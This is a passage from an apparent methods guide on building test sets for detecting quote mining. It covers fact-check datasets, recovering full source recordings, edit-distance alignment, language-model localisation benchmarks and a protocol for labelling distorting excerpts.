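Altuncu and colleagues wanted to include outlets that have no rating scale, so they could not standardise the verdicts with a lookup table alone. Their dataset contains 118,112 fact-checked claims in English from 39 organisations. They converted the verdicts to six classes: true, partially true, false, misleading, unverifiable and other.

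They began by reading every distinct verdict shorter than five words. They could easily assign 68 of these to a class, which covered 72,309 fact-checks, or 61 percent of the dataset. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, on these fact-checks to predict the class from an article's text, and applied it to the rest. They then checked the 1,564 predictions with a confidence below 50 percent and corrected the wrong ones.

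The model correctly classified 84.9 percent of the held-out fact-checks. At that rate, it would have misclassified about 6,900 of the remaining 45,800, far more than the researchers checked by hand. The real number could be higher or lower, because the model learned from outlets with short verdicts and many of the remaining articles have longer ones. Overall accuracy also does not measure how well the model recognises "misleading", the class that matters most here.

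Even a perfect model would leave quote mining mixed with other things, because "Misleading" has no subdivisions and an article that rates a distorted quotation false falls in the same class as those about invented quotes. But FACTors also keeps each article's original verdict, title and web address, so a builder can ignore the six classes and search the original wording. The dataset is well suited to this, though it lacks Reuters, *The Washington Post* and Deutsche Welle, whose sites the researchers could not collect.

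#### AVeriTeC

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) added a class that comes closer to quote mining. Its annotators labelled 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last class includes claims that are technically true but leave out important context. The paper's example is "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only run unopposed.

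The class makes up 6.4 percent of the training data, 7.6 percent of the development data and 6.3 percent of the test data, or about 300 claims in all. It also includes claims on which reliable sources disagree and claims about situations that have recently changed, so not all 300 are misleading by omission.

The dataset also marks the type of each claim. About 440 are "quote verification", where the main task is to check whether someone said the quoted words. If cherry-picking is as common among these as in the whole dataset, around 30 claims have both labels. Builders can easily read all 30, but some will not be quote mining.

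The dataset excludes some quote mining. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded claims that required analyzing images or recordings, including media taken out of context. A claim from a video could stay if an annotator could understand and verify it without watching. They also discarded claims when annotators could not agree on a verdict after two rounds, which may well have removed quotations that mislead only some readers.

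For the claims that remain, the wording affects the label, as it does at Snopes. "Zelenskyy said the US will have to send their sons and daughters" is technically true but omits the condition, so it fits the cherry-picking label. The implied claim in the test record is "Zelenskyy said the US will have to send soldiers to fight in Ukraine's present war", which an annotator who had read the whole answer would probably label refuted. A quote-mining test set needs the implied claim spelled out, but the more clearly it is spelled out, the less likely the case is to be labeled cherry-picking.

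#### VeriTaS

Rothermel and colleagues separate the different ways in which a post can mislead. Their dataset, VeriTaS, scores each claim from −1 to 1 on four properties:

- media authenticity: whether the image or video is free of fabrication
- media contextualisation: whether the claim puts the image or video in its correct context
- veracity: whether the text of the claim is true
- context coverage: whether the claim avoids giving a false impression by omitting crucial context

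Four language models read the fact-check article and score the claim. The pipeline averages their scores and discards claims on which the models differ by more than 1. A score below −1/3 is a failure. The overall score, called integrity, is the lowest of the scores for contextualisation, veracity and context coverage.

Context coverage is the property that best describes quote mining, but only 192 claims in the released dataset (1.5 percent) fail on it, while 12,446 pass and 4 are uncertain. By comparison, 6,539 claims fail on veracity, and 5,726 of the 12,019 images and videos (48 percent) fail on contextualisation.

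These figures do not mean that misleading omissions are rare, because failures were fairly common among the original claims that reached the context check. Most misleading claims never reach it, since the pipeline checks the properties in order and stops if a claim fails on contextualisation or veracity. Most of the claims that pass are corrected versions of false claims, which language models wrote to balance the dataset. The researchers count only 147 original claims that pass every check.

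The Zelenskyy clip would probably not be one of the 192. The video is genuine, so it would pass on authenticity. It could fail on contextualisation, because the caption misrepresents what the clip shows. If it passed, the text would be checked next. An earlier stage of the pipeline uses the fact-check article to rewrite each claim as a complete statement, so the implied claim would probably appear in full and fail on veracity. Only a claim that stayed close to the quoted words would reach the context coverage check and fail there.

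Tests with human annotators do not show how reliably the pipeline finds such failures. The annotators agreed with it on context coverage for 99.1 percent of 116 claims, counting only whether the result was pass, fail or uncertain. But almost every claim passes, so a system that passed everything would score nearly as well. They agreed with it on contextualisation for 91.3 percent of 173 claims. Rothermel and colleagues traced some of the disagreements to the models, which sometimes assessed the text of the claim instead of the media. This mistake is easy to make with a clipped speech, because the text is often about what the speaker says in the video.

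VeriTaS can still supply candidates. Researchers with access can filter the roughly 104,000 collected claims by property, including unreleased ones. Someone building a test set could read all the claims that fail on context coverage, then search those that fail on contextualisation or veracity for claims about what somebody said.

### Keeping quote mining identifiable

None of these conversions puts all quote mining in one class. Applied to the Zelenskyy clip, they give the following results.

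| Method | Likely result for the clip | How a builder could find it again |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Middle class or false, depending on the outlet; "Clipped Quote" may have no rule | Only through the original rating, if the dataset kept it |
| FACTors | Misleading or false, depending on the outlet or the model's prediction | Search the original verdicts and titles |
| AVeriTeC | Cherry-picking if the claim repeats his words, refuted if it states the implied claim | Filter for quote verification and read the refuted claims as well |
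| VeriTaS | Failure on contextualisation or veracity, and only rarely on context coverage | Filter by property, then search for claims about what he said |

FACTors is the most practical of the four for finding cases, because it preserves the outlets' own words. VeriTaS has the best structure for recording them, if the builder does not stop at the first failure. In a quote-mining case the implied claim is false and the excerpt also lacks context, so a scheme that records only one of these facts cannot identify the case as quote mining.

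A builder can adopt that structure by keeping the original rating, its date and the outlet, and answering four questions about every candidate:

1. Are the words or footage genuine?
2. Is the excerpt one continuous passage?
3. Does the post give the right speaker, date and place?
4. Does the same source contain the context that changes the meaning?

For the Zelenskyy clip, all four answers are yes. An old flood video fails on the date, and the Bradlee quotation fails on continuity. A bare unemployment figure usually fails on the last question because last year's figure is in another document. Whoever reads the article to decide whether a case is usable must find out most of this anyway, so recording the answers adds little work. The builder can then select every case with four yes answers, whether the outlet called it "Missing Context", "Clipped Quote" or "False".

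## Recovering the full original source

A fact-check may report that an excerpt left out important context from the same speech, but a test-set builder needs the full speech to confirm this. The links in the archives seldom lead to it, because most point to the misleading post.

That post is an appearance, which Rothermel and colleagues define as the original location where a claim surfaced. The full source is the complete speech, interview or document that the excerpt came from. For the Zelenskyy clip, the tweet with the 18-second video and its caption is an appearance, and the two-hour press conference is the full source.

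A test case needs both the appearance, which shows exactly where the excerpt starts and ends and how it was framed, and the full source, which shows what the excerpt left out. The same recording can be an appearance in one case and the full source in another. Marjorie Taylor Greene's conference speech is an appearance of the false claim about Zelenskyy, but it would be the full source if someone took a clip of Greene from it.

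A deleted post is easier to replace than a lost original source. Fact-checkers often quote the post's caption and describe its clip, as KG did for Zelenskyy, so someone building a test set can reconstruct much of the post from the fact-check article.

### Why the quoted passage is not enough

A fact-checker who quotes only the decisive passage, such as Zelenskyy's one answer, spares the detector the search through the rest of the source.

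In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) measured how much such narrowing helps in a related task. Language models had to find slightly reworded quotations in the transcript of a four-hour sitting of the US House of Representatives. Their accuracy rose by 4 to 50 percentage points when a program first reduced the transcript to a short stretch around the likely match, and the weaker models gained most. A detector also has to find the relevant sentences, but it must then weigh them, so the effect on a detector could be larger or smaller.

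Fact-checkers also edit what they quote, as FactCheck.org did with its "[our]", and they may shorten a long answer with ellipses. The speaker may return to the subject an hour later, and the fact-checker may have missed that remark or had no room for it. Someone who labels the case from the article alone would not find the remark and could only repeat the fact-checker's judgement.

The wording of the quoted passage makes a good search term for finding the full source. A builder can also test a detector separately on the passage and on the full source. If the detector succeeds only on the passage, it can interpret the context but fails to find it in a long recording.

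### Finding the source

The search goes from the cheapest method to the most laborious:

1. Open every link in the fact-check, including any list of sources at the end, and then the links in other outlets' articles about the same excerpt.
2. Look for a MediaReview record and check its fields for the original media.
3. Search for the event by speaker, date and place. Official transcripts, parliamentary records, broadcasters' archives and full uploads on video platforms are all worth trying, as is C-SPAN, an American network that broadcasts and archives political events.
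4. Save a copy of the full source, and note its address, its length and the date of the download.
5. Find the excerpt in the saved copy and record where it begins and ends.

For the Zelenskyy press conference the first step is enough, while the Romney case fails at the third.

MediaReview has several fields that could help, which Ryan describes as follows.

| Field | Content | Use for a test case |
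|---|---|---|
| contentUrl | Address of the post with the media that the fact-checker examined | Leads to the appearance |
| originalMediaLink | Address of the original, unmanipulated version, if available | May lead to the full source |
| originalMediaContextDescription | A short sentence about the original context | May name the event or date |
| startTime, endTime | Times of the edit in the video | Describe the appearance |

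The time stamps mark an edit in the video that the fact-checker examined. The position field refers to the full source, so a builder cannot copy the time stamps into it. An uncut clip has no edit to mark, so its time stamps may well be blank.

The originalMediaLink field is more promising, but the original version of a clip could be a two-minute television report that itself left out most of the speech. The builder should keep looking until they find a source that covers the whole event. A search found no count of how often fact-checkers provide this link.

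Official transcripts help identify an event because they are easy to search and usually name the speaker. If the excerpt is a clip, however, the full source should be the recording, because the audience heard the spoken words. The transcript is the better choice when the excerpt circulated as text copied from it. If the recording and transcript differ in the decisive sentence, the builder should keep both.

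In video archives, the date of a broadcast is not always the date of the speech. McCammon notes that C-SPAN's broadcasts may mix live floor debate with committee hearings and replays of earlier proceedings.

The saved copy keeps the test case usable if an upload disappears. It also keeps the clip's timestamps valid, since different uploads of one event can start at different moments. *The Telegraph*'s and Reuters's videos of the press conference are offset by 29 seconds, which is longer than the Zelenskyy clip itself, so timestamps from one video would miss the clip entirely in the other.

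### Locating the excerpt in a long transcript

An exact text search is the quickest way to find an excerpt, but it often fails. McCammon compared the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings in the US Congress, with automatic transcripts of the same debates and described several reasons the texts differ.

Editors lightly revise the Record and use colons and semicolons that match no clear pause in speech. Speech recognition software leaves out words it recognised with low confidence, confuses words that sound alike, and often treats the full stop in "Mr." as the end of a sentence. It may also transcribe "Rule XX" as "Rule 20" and "LGBTQ+" as "L, G, B, T, Q, plus". If a language model copied the quotation, it may have changed "will not" to "won't" even though the prompt asked for the exact words.

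The builder can remove many of these differences by normalising both texts. This typically means converting them to lower case, deleting punctuation, expanding contractions, and writing numbers and abbreviations consistently.

Next, a program can search the transcript for candidate windows, which are stretches about as long as the excerpt that share several uncommon words with it. For the Zelenskyy clip, "sons", "daughters" and "NATO" would narrow two hours to a few places. The windows should vary somewhat in length, since the excerpt or the transcript may contain words that the other lacks.

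The program then scores each window by its edit distance from the excerpt. The Levenshtein distance D(a, b) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns text a into text b. Here the units are words, although many programs count letters. Dividing by the length of the longer text makes short and long excerpts comparable:

d(a, b) = D(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Here, |a| and |b| are the word counts of the excerpt and the window. A value of 0 means the texts are identical, and 1 means no words line up.

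To compute D, a program fills in a grid in which D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of a and the first j words of b. The edges are D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because turning a text into nothing takes one deletion per word. Every other cell follows from its neighbours:

D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

The options are to delete a word, insert one, or pair the two current words. Pairing adds c to the distance, where c is 0 if the words match and 1 if they don't. The last cell of the grid gives the distance between the two whole texts.

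KG transcribed the interpreter's words in the Zelenskyy clip, "it's NATO that we're talking about", as "its a nature that we are talking about". The builder could expand "we're" to "we are" and write both "it's" and "its" as "its", because transcribers often confuse them.

| KG's version | The interpreter's words | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| its | its | none |
| a | (nothing) | deletion |
| nature | nato | substitution |
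| that | that | none |
| we | we | none |
| are | are | none |
| talking | talking | none |
| about | about | none |

The alignment needs two edits and the longer text has eight words, so d = 2/8 = 0.25. Without normalisation, "its" would not match "it's", nor would "we are" match "we're", so the distance would be 5/8, or about 0.63, and a program might reject the correct window.

A low distance does not prove that the quotation is genuine, because the formula gives every word the same weight, whether it is "a", "not" or "would". The doctored "I support this initiative" from Facebook's 2020 example is only one edit away from the five-word window "I would support this initiative", so d = 0.2. That is closer to its source than KG's honest but faulty transcription is.

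A person therefore has to check the best windows and read every remaining difference, preferably while listening to the recording. This also catches repeated phrases. Zelenskyy mentions "sons and daughters" twice in quick succession, once for each country. A campaigning politician may use the same lines in town after town, so the builder needs the clip's date or setting to choose the right event.

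#### When the wording is not exact

Edit distance is of little use when the archive holds only a paraphrase. Matos, Lima and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts*. Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, had summarised 6,685 false claims by former president Jair Bolsonaro in a sentence each, and the researchers wanted to find the moment in a video when he made each claim.

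The researchers transcribed the videos with the speech recognition model Whisper, which split the text into segments of up to 30 seconds. A language model for Brazilian Portuguese then converted each claim and each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. The researchers paired each claim with the segment whose embedding was most similar, along with the segments before and after it. They discarded pairs that scored below 0.7 because those had turned out not to match in meaning.

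This left 2,996 pairs for two annotators to check. They matched 2,373 claims, then removed 18 they disagreed about, leaving 2,355. About a fifth of the high-scoring candidates did not lead to a match, so candidates found with embeddings still need a manual check. Builders could use the method to find the right part of a recording, then use edit distance to find the exact words.

#### Word-level positions

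A 30-second segment is too coarse for quote mining. The 18-second Zelenskyy clip would fit inside one, probably along with the condition that the clip leaves out. Storing the whole segment as the excerpt would then restore the missing context, and the excerpt would no longer be misleading.

Michel, Epure and Cerisara (2025), in *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech*, needed finer positions to match audiobook recordings with the printed books. They transcribed each recording with a timestamp for every word, then looked for places where the transcript closely matched the book. They kept the longest chain of matches that came in the same order in both texts. Finally, they computed a Levenshtein alignment over the text this chain covered, which gave timestamps for the book's words.

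Builders can use the same method when they have both a recording and an official transcript. Requiring matches to appear in the same order in both helps with repeated phrases, because a chance match in the wrong part of the text usually breaks that order. The alignment would be rougher than for audiobooks, whose narrators read from the page, because politicians depart from their scripts and editors later revise the record.

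### Ellipses and splices

The builder should split a quotation at each ellipsis, locate the pieces separately in the source and record a start and an end for each. A program that treats the quotation as one continuous text will count every omitted word as an edit, and a long omission can cause it to rank a wrong passage above the correct one.

The positions of the pieces in the source then show how the quotation was cut. If the pieces come from one speech and appear in their original order, a few words apart, the quotation may be an ordinary abridgement. If they are out of order or come from different recordings, it is a splice, like the Bradlee quotation. The chain method would drop parts of a reordered splice if applied to the whole quotation, because it keeps only pieces that follow the source's order.

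Some cuts have no ellipsis, like the one the promoters of *Lost* made. Aligning the quotation with the source shows such a cut as a run of source words missing from the quotation. Speech recognition errors can also produce short runs, so someone has to listen to the passage.

With a clip, the builder can also compare durations. If an 18-second clip is continuous and runs at normal speed, its first and last words should be 18 seconds apart in the full recording. If they are 40 seconds apart, somebody has probably removed something. A slowed-down clip, like the Pelosi video, runs longer than the same passage in the full recording.

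Language models can create splices by accident. McCammon describes a related project in which GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a passage. It usually did, but in one case it joined sentences that were not adjacent. Each was close to the speaker's words, and together they read naturally. It is safer to have the model return the text's position and an ordinary program copy the text from the transcript.

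### How often models find the right place

TimeStampEval comes closest to measuring this step. McCammon was building an automated podcast that combined narration with House floor recordings, and needed exact start and end times for each quotation.

The main test used a sitting of 11 June 2025, whose transcript had 2,772 sentences and about 120,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. McCammon chose 60 passages, 12 each of one, two, three, five and ten sentences, spread across the transcript. Six models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families tried to locate each passage three times. For a second test, McCammon used another run of Gemini 2.5 Pro to alter the passages by changing punctuation or contractions, swapping in synonyms, or lightly rewording them.

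With the best transcript layout, the models together gave exact times for 75.9 percent of verbatim single sentences, 93.1 percent of two-sentence passages and 76.4 percent of ten-sentence passages. Accuracy averaged 4 to 10 points lower for reworded passages. Placing the quotation before the transcript in the prompt, instead of after it, improved accuracy by 3 to 20 points, depending on the model and format.

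GPT-5 did much better than the average. It found every passage of two, three or five sentences in all three attempts, and 88.9 percent of single sentences. One sentence it missed each time was a member's request to address the House for one minute and to revise and extend his or her remarks. Members make this request routinely, so the transcript probably contained several near copies. Many excerpts that circulate online are just as short, though usually more distinctive.

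The method that worked best for reworded passages resembles the one described above. RapidFuzz, a conventional program, first found the likely area by letter-level matching, and a language model then chose the exact boundaries from that snippet. This cut the average response time from about 16 seconds to 8, and the cost of each correct answer from 5.5 cents to less than half a cent. For verbatim quotations, McCammon recommends conventional matching alone.

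McCammon tested what happens when a builder has the wrong recording by asking the models to find sentences from the next day's sitting. The three GPT-5 models correctly reported every passage as absent. The Gemini models made mistakes only with longer passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worst, giving a false position in 4 of 18 trials (22.2 percent) with ten-sentence passages. That is too few trials for a precise error rate, but the errors are reason to check the text at every position a model returns.

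Length was a smaller problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash located more than 95 percent of verbatim passages in transcripts of up to 400,000 tokens, and 84 percent at 900,000. It located about 85 percent of reworded passages at the shorter lengths and 69 percent at 900,000. A 25-hour speech by Senator Cory Booker came to about 640,000 tokens, so a press conference is well under 400,000.

These results may not carry over fully to quote mining. A model wrote the rewordings, and real differences between a clip and an official record could be larger or of a different kind. None of the passages was a splice. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

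The unit of measurement matters more. TimeStampEval counts an answer as exact if it begins and ends at the right sentence boundaries, but the Zelenskyy clip begins mid-sentence, right after the condition. A model with a perfect score could therefore return a position that includes the condition. Single-sentence errors, which some uses can tolerate, are serious here for the same reason. They made up at most about 5 percent of answers in the best layout and 12 to 16 percent in the worst.

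### What the published losses measure

A search found no published figure for how often full sources can be recovered. The available figures describe related losses, mostly of appearances.

| Figure | Counted by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | Rothermel and colleagues | ClaimReview records that give the address of an appearance |
| 52.8% | Rothermel and colleagues | Fact-checks without a usable appearance, even after a language model had searched the articles for links |
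| 67% | Duke Reporters' Lab | Archive links in MediaReview records that still displayed the post's image or video in 2022 |
| 80% | Duke Reporters' Lab | The same, for links to the archive Perma.cc only |
| 525 videos, from a list of 6,685 claims | Matos and colleagues | Videos that the researchers downloaded for BOL4Y, their dataset of Bolsonaro's claims |

The 52.8 percent is about 105,000 of the 199,000 fact-checks that reached a decision at this stage of the VeriTaS pipeline. At that rate, a builder with 185 articles left from 200 candidates would find usable appearances for about 87 of them and none for the other 98.

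A person working by hand would probably do better. Rothermel and colleagues left out videos longer than five minutes or larger than 128 megabytes, which may account for part of the loss. They also report that an improved version of their download software was significantly more successful in early 2026, so the software, rather than missing posts, caused some earlier failures. Because of the five-minute limit, VeriTaS may contain an 18-second clip but would not keep the two-hour press conference as one of its videos.

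Builders can recover some deleted posts from archives. Almost 40 percent of the roughly 496,000 appearances in the VeriTaS data have a link to an archived copy. Archives typically save images and video at reduced resolution, which matters little if the builder mainly needs the speech. Copies taken from the fact-check article are worse, because they often carry the fact-checker's labels or other edits, which could reveal the verdict to a detector.

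But archive links may also fail. The Duke lab found that fact-checkers had entered an archive link in about a quarter of the relevant MediaReview fields, and a third of those links no longer displayed the media. The lab later built MediaVault, its own archive for checked posts. According to Duke Reporters' Lab's *Lab News*, MediaVault has since late 2024 generated public links that keep working after the creator or the platform removes a post. It is free to journalists, fact-checkers and others who work to debunk misinformation. MediaVault preserves the posts where claims appeared, so it would save the Zelenskyy tweet but usually not the press conference.

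The BOL4Y figure needs the most caution because it compares claims with videos. The 6,685 claims came from 1,595 sources, including news articles and written posts, which would not belong in a video dataset. Matos and colleagues do not report how many video links failed. They also had 121 transcripts from Aos Fatos for claims without a source link. Aos Fatos listed only one source per claim, but Bolsonaro had repeated most of the claims, so another recording may exist where the listed one is gone.

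Annotators could locate at least one claim in 430 of the 525 downloaded videos. The other 95, or 18 percent, contributed nothing, so having the right recording does not guarantee finding the words in it. The quotations in a quote-mining set should be easier to find than Aos Fatos's summaries, since they are supposed to be verbatim.

Full sources may survive better than misleading posts. Platforms and users delete posts after a fact-check, while governments and broadcasters have reasons to keep complete recordings. But a campaign speech in a small town may never have had a complete public recording. The Zelenskyy and Romney cases had opposite outcomes, and two cases are too few to estimate the overall rate. Builders can measure this rate by reporting how many full sources they looked for and how many they found.

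### Which cases go missing

This loss matters more because it probably isn't random. The remaining cases probably over-represent heads of government, national broadcasters and formal events, which leave complete recordings. Local meetings, radio interviews, deleted livestreams and private talks are more likely to drop out. Links in older cases have also had more time to break.

Some of this selection happens before the builder begins. A fact-checker who cannot find the full speech has little basis for writing that a clip lacks context, so the clips whose sources are hardest to find may never enter an archive.

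It is hard to predict whether including the missing cases would make a detector look better or worse. A language model is more likely to have seen a famous speech in training, which makes the surviving cases easier. But formal events can be very long, which makes the missing context harder to find.

A builder can at least show how much the missing sources could affect recall. Suppose a search finds 100 distorting excerpts, full sources exist for 60 of them, and the detector flags 48 of those 60. Its recall on the test set is 80 percent. Its recall on all 100 would be 48 percent if it missed the other 40 and 88 percent if it caught them all. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range is wide enough that the 80 percent may not hold for all quote mining.

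For each case lost because the full source could not be found, the builder can record the speaker's role, the type of event, the language, the year and the point at which the search failed. These records help show which kinds of case the test set lacks. If most of the lost cases are radio interviews, for example, the published results should include a warning that they hardly cover radio. The builder might also look for a few more radio cases with surviving recordings.

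### Publishing the sources

Saving a recording does not necessarily give a builder the right to publish it. Broadcasters, publishers and speakers may hold the copyright, which may also cover transcripts. The rules differ between countries, so a large release needs legal advice.

Existing datasets differ in how they share source material. Matos and colleagues released their videos, audio and transcripts to the public. Rothermel and colleagues give VeriTaS only to eligible researchers who request it. They restrict access to comply with copyright, to prevent automated scraping, and because some of the content may no longer be online. McCammon avoided the copyright problem by using a recording from the Clerk of the House, which is in the public domain in the United States.

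Another option is to publish the excerpts, labels, positions and links, and let users fetch the full sources. This reduces the copyright risk, but links break, so later users may test their detectors on fewer cases than earlier users did. The two groups' scores would then not be comparable. Builders who choose this option should keep private copies and state a date on which all the links worked.

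Users also need a way to confirm that they have fetched the right recording. Publishing the recording's length and the first and last few words of the excerpt is more practical than publishing a checksum, a short code computed from a file, because a checksum identifies only exact copies and differs for the same video at another quality. Users can check that the words occur at the stated position, and correct the times if another upload starts earlier or later.

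## Labelling each case, and the effect of wrong labels

Once a builder has the excerpt and its full source, someone has to decide whether the excerpt distorts the source. The fact-checker's rating can inform that decision but can't simply be copied as the label, because fact-checkers rate posts and statements rather than excerpts.

### Why the rating cannot serve as the label

A fact-checker may give a single verdict to a post that contains a clipped speech, an invented statistic and a false date. If the verdict is "false" because of the statistic, the clip may still represent the speech fairly. Outlets can also agree on the facts but rate a claim differently. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a claim that members of the US Congress had given themselves a 21 percent pay raise. Snopes and PolitiFact both found that salaries had not changed since 2009.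 Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because a 2022 spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets.

The rating may also depend on who wrote the article. In an appendix, *Rating preference across authors* (2023), Lee and colleagues show that some Snopes writers gave a higher share of extreme ratings, such as True or False, while others favoured middle ratings such as Mixture. The writers may simply cover different subjects, so this doesn't prove that any of them is harsher. Poynter (2017) called rating an editorial method rather than a scientific one, and warned that editors' judgement may shift over time. A published rating also doesn't show how close the decision was. According to Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, fact-checkers often work together and revise their assessments until they reach a consensus.

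Outlets sometimes withdraw a verdict. In September 2020 PolitiFact published a fact-check that relied partly on researchers who said nobody could have manipulated the virus that causes Covid-19. In May 2021 it removed the article from its database pending a review, because more people now disputed that assertion. Friedman quotes PolitiFact's note on the removal in *Checking the Fact Checkers*. A dataset collected between those dates could still contain the old rating. A quote-mining verdict might also need to change if a fuller recording surfaces after the first articles appear.

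### A labelling protocol

The protocol below turns the two entailment judgements into steps that several people can carry out in the same way.

1. Write the implied claim from the excerpt and its framing, before opening the full source.
2. Judge the excerpt alone. Does it support the claim, contradict it or leave it open?
3. Read the full source and judge the same claim again, without rewording it.
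4. Label the case "distorting" if the excerpt supports the claim and the full source does not. Label it "faithful" if both support it. If the excerpt alone does not support the claim, reject the case.
5. Mark the case "disputed" if people who have read the full source still disagree and can give their reasons.

The claim has to be written first because knowing the full context affects how people word it. Someone who knows that Zelenskyy was talking about an attack on NATO could easily write "Zelenskyy demanded American troops for Ukraine". The case looks clear because the full answer doesn't support that claim, but the clip doesn't support it either.

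Whoever found the case has usually read the fact-check and knows the answer, so a second person should write the claim, using only the excerpt, the caption and the date. Schlichtkrull and colleagues separated the roles similarly when they built AVeriTeC. One annotator collected evidence and gave a verdict, then another, who had not seen the fact-check article, gave a verdict from that evidence alone. If the verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps. In the finished dataset, 28.1 percent of training claims, 24.4 percent of development claims and 25.1 percent of test claims went through this second round. Some mismatches may have come from thin evidence rather than different judgements.

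The people who checked the VeriTaS labels read the fact-check article first. This was appropriate because Rothermel and colleagues wanted to know whether their software had interpreted the articles correctly. A quote-mining labeller who read the article first might repeat the fact-checker's conclusion.

For each distorting excerpt, the labeller should also note which sentence in the full source changed the answer and where it appears. In the Zelenskyy case, that sentence contains the condition the clip omits. A labeller who can't point to such a sentence may be relying on the rating.

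### Which omissions count

Every excerpt leaves something out, so a labeller who looks only for missing context will find it in every one. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) faced a related problem in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, when evaluating software that breaks a long text into short claims so that a fact-checking system can check each one. They argue that people cannot consistently judge whether a claim has "sufficient" context, and that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse.

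In one example, a text says that John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with a host's free-market views in a podcast about electric vehicles. The software extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checking system might then find that Smith opposes regulation in health care and call the claim false, although the original text was accurate. The missing detail about the podcast therefore matters. By contrast, a claim that "the court" helped secure George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount does not need to name the court, because only one court fits.

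To apply the test, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible. They then search for evidence on each version and check whether the evidence supports it. In one bad outcome, evidence supports the short version but not the full one, a pattern similar to what a distorting excerpt produces. In the opposite bad outcome, evidence supports only the full version, which resembles a sound claim with a badly chosen excerpt.

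The labelling protocol applies the same idea, but a quote-mining labeller keeps the claim fixed and adds context to the excerpt, whereas Metropolitansky and Larson add context to the claim.

The words "from true to false" are too narrow for cases like Romney's, where the full source removes support for the claim without contradicting it. Labellers should follow Metropolitansky and Larson's formal test, which covers such cases because it checks only whether evidence supports a claim.

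By this standard, omitting the reporter's question about polls from the Zelenskyy clip is harmless, because the answer would change if the condition were restored but not if only the question were.

AVeriTeC shows how looser rules can mislabel claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a simple system that labelled a claim "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" whenever it classified some of the evidence as supporting the claim and some as refuting it. Even when the system used evidence that people had collected, only about 10 percent of the claims it gave this label belonged in the class. Often the evidence it classified as refuting only added context to a true claim.

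### Two contested quotations

Well-known political quotations are a hard test of the protocol, because people who have read the whole speech still argue about them.

In July 2012 President Barack Obama told a campaign audience in Roanoke, Virginia, "If you've got a business — you didn't build that. Somebody else made that happen." Mitt Romney's campaign presented this as an insult to people who had started businesses. Read alone, the two sentences support the implied claim that Obama said business owners did not build their own businesses. In the full speech, Obama had just mentioned teachers, roads and bridges, so "that" could refer to them. He then credited success to both individual initiative and things people do together. The full speech does not support the claim, so the excerpt is distorting.

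Obama's critics have a grammatical argument. "A business" is the nearest noun to "that", and "roads and bridges" would normally call for "those". Their reading of the sentence is fair, but hard to reconcile with what Obama said next about individual initiative.

In March 2024 Donald Trump told a rally near Dayton, Ohio, that if he was not elected, "it's going to be a bloodbath for the country". Joe Biden's campaign treated this as a threat of political violence. Trump had just promised a 100 percent tariff on imported cars, and he returned to car sales right afterwards. "Bloodbath" therefore most naturally means economic ruin, so the excerpt is probably distorting too.

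The Trump case is harder to label. He widened the prediction from the car industry to the country and added that this would be "the least of it". Earlier in the rally, he had praised people imprisoned for the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A labeller who read only the passage about cars would miss that praise. One who read the whole speech might think it leaves open whether Trump also meant violence. The excerpt would then still be distorting, because a speech that leaves a claim open does not support it. But a labeller who thought the speech made the violent meaning very probable would call the excerpt faithful. If labellers disagree in this way, the builder should record the case as disputed.

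A milder implied claim reverses the label in both cases.

| Speaker | Implied claim | Excerpt alone | Full source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | He said business owners did not build their businesses | Supports | Does not support | Distorting |
| Obama | He said business owners owe part of their success to others | Supports | Supports | Faithful |
| Trump | He said there would be political violence if he lost | Supports | Probably does not support | Distorting, perhaps disputed |
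| Trump | He predicted disaster for the country if he lost | Supports | Supports | Faithful |

The implied claim should therefore come from a particular post or advertisement, not from the general controversy. Metropolitansky and Larson treat an ambiguity in a sentence as resolved only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, and that standard is useful here. If two people write materially different claims for the same post, the builder can record both or drop the case.

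Labellers' politics may also affect their answers. A builder can ask people with different political sympathies to label both cases, then check whether they are consistently stricter with one side.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Builders could trust ratings more if independent fact-checkers nearly always agreed. Lee and colleagues compared 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. They used a program to match claims with similar wording, and found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims (6.4 percent). The two outlets gave the same rating to 521 of these (69.6 percent). The researchers then examined the other 228 by hand.

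| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more specific ratings, such as Miscaptioned | 98 |
| The outlets focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes rated the claim Unproven and PolitiFact rated it False, because of timing | 13 |
| The outlets contradicted each other | 1 |

Of the 749 pairs, 692 were really about the same claim. The outlets differed in focus or contradicted each other in 60 of those, or about 9 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement is high, since only one pair was a real contradiction. That is too generous for a builder who wants to copy ratings, because a difference in focus matters when the label depends on which part of a post is misleading.

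The one contradiction concerned the meaning of a quotation. The American politician Ben Carson wrote in a 2014 column that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated the claim Mostly False. Under the labelling protocol, this case would be a good candidate for "disputed".

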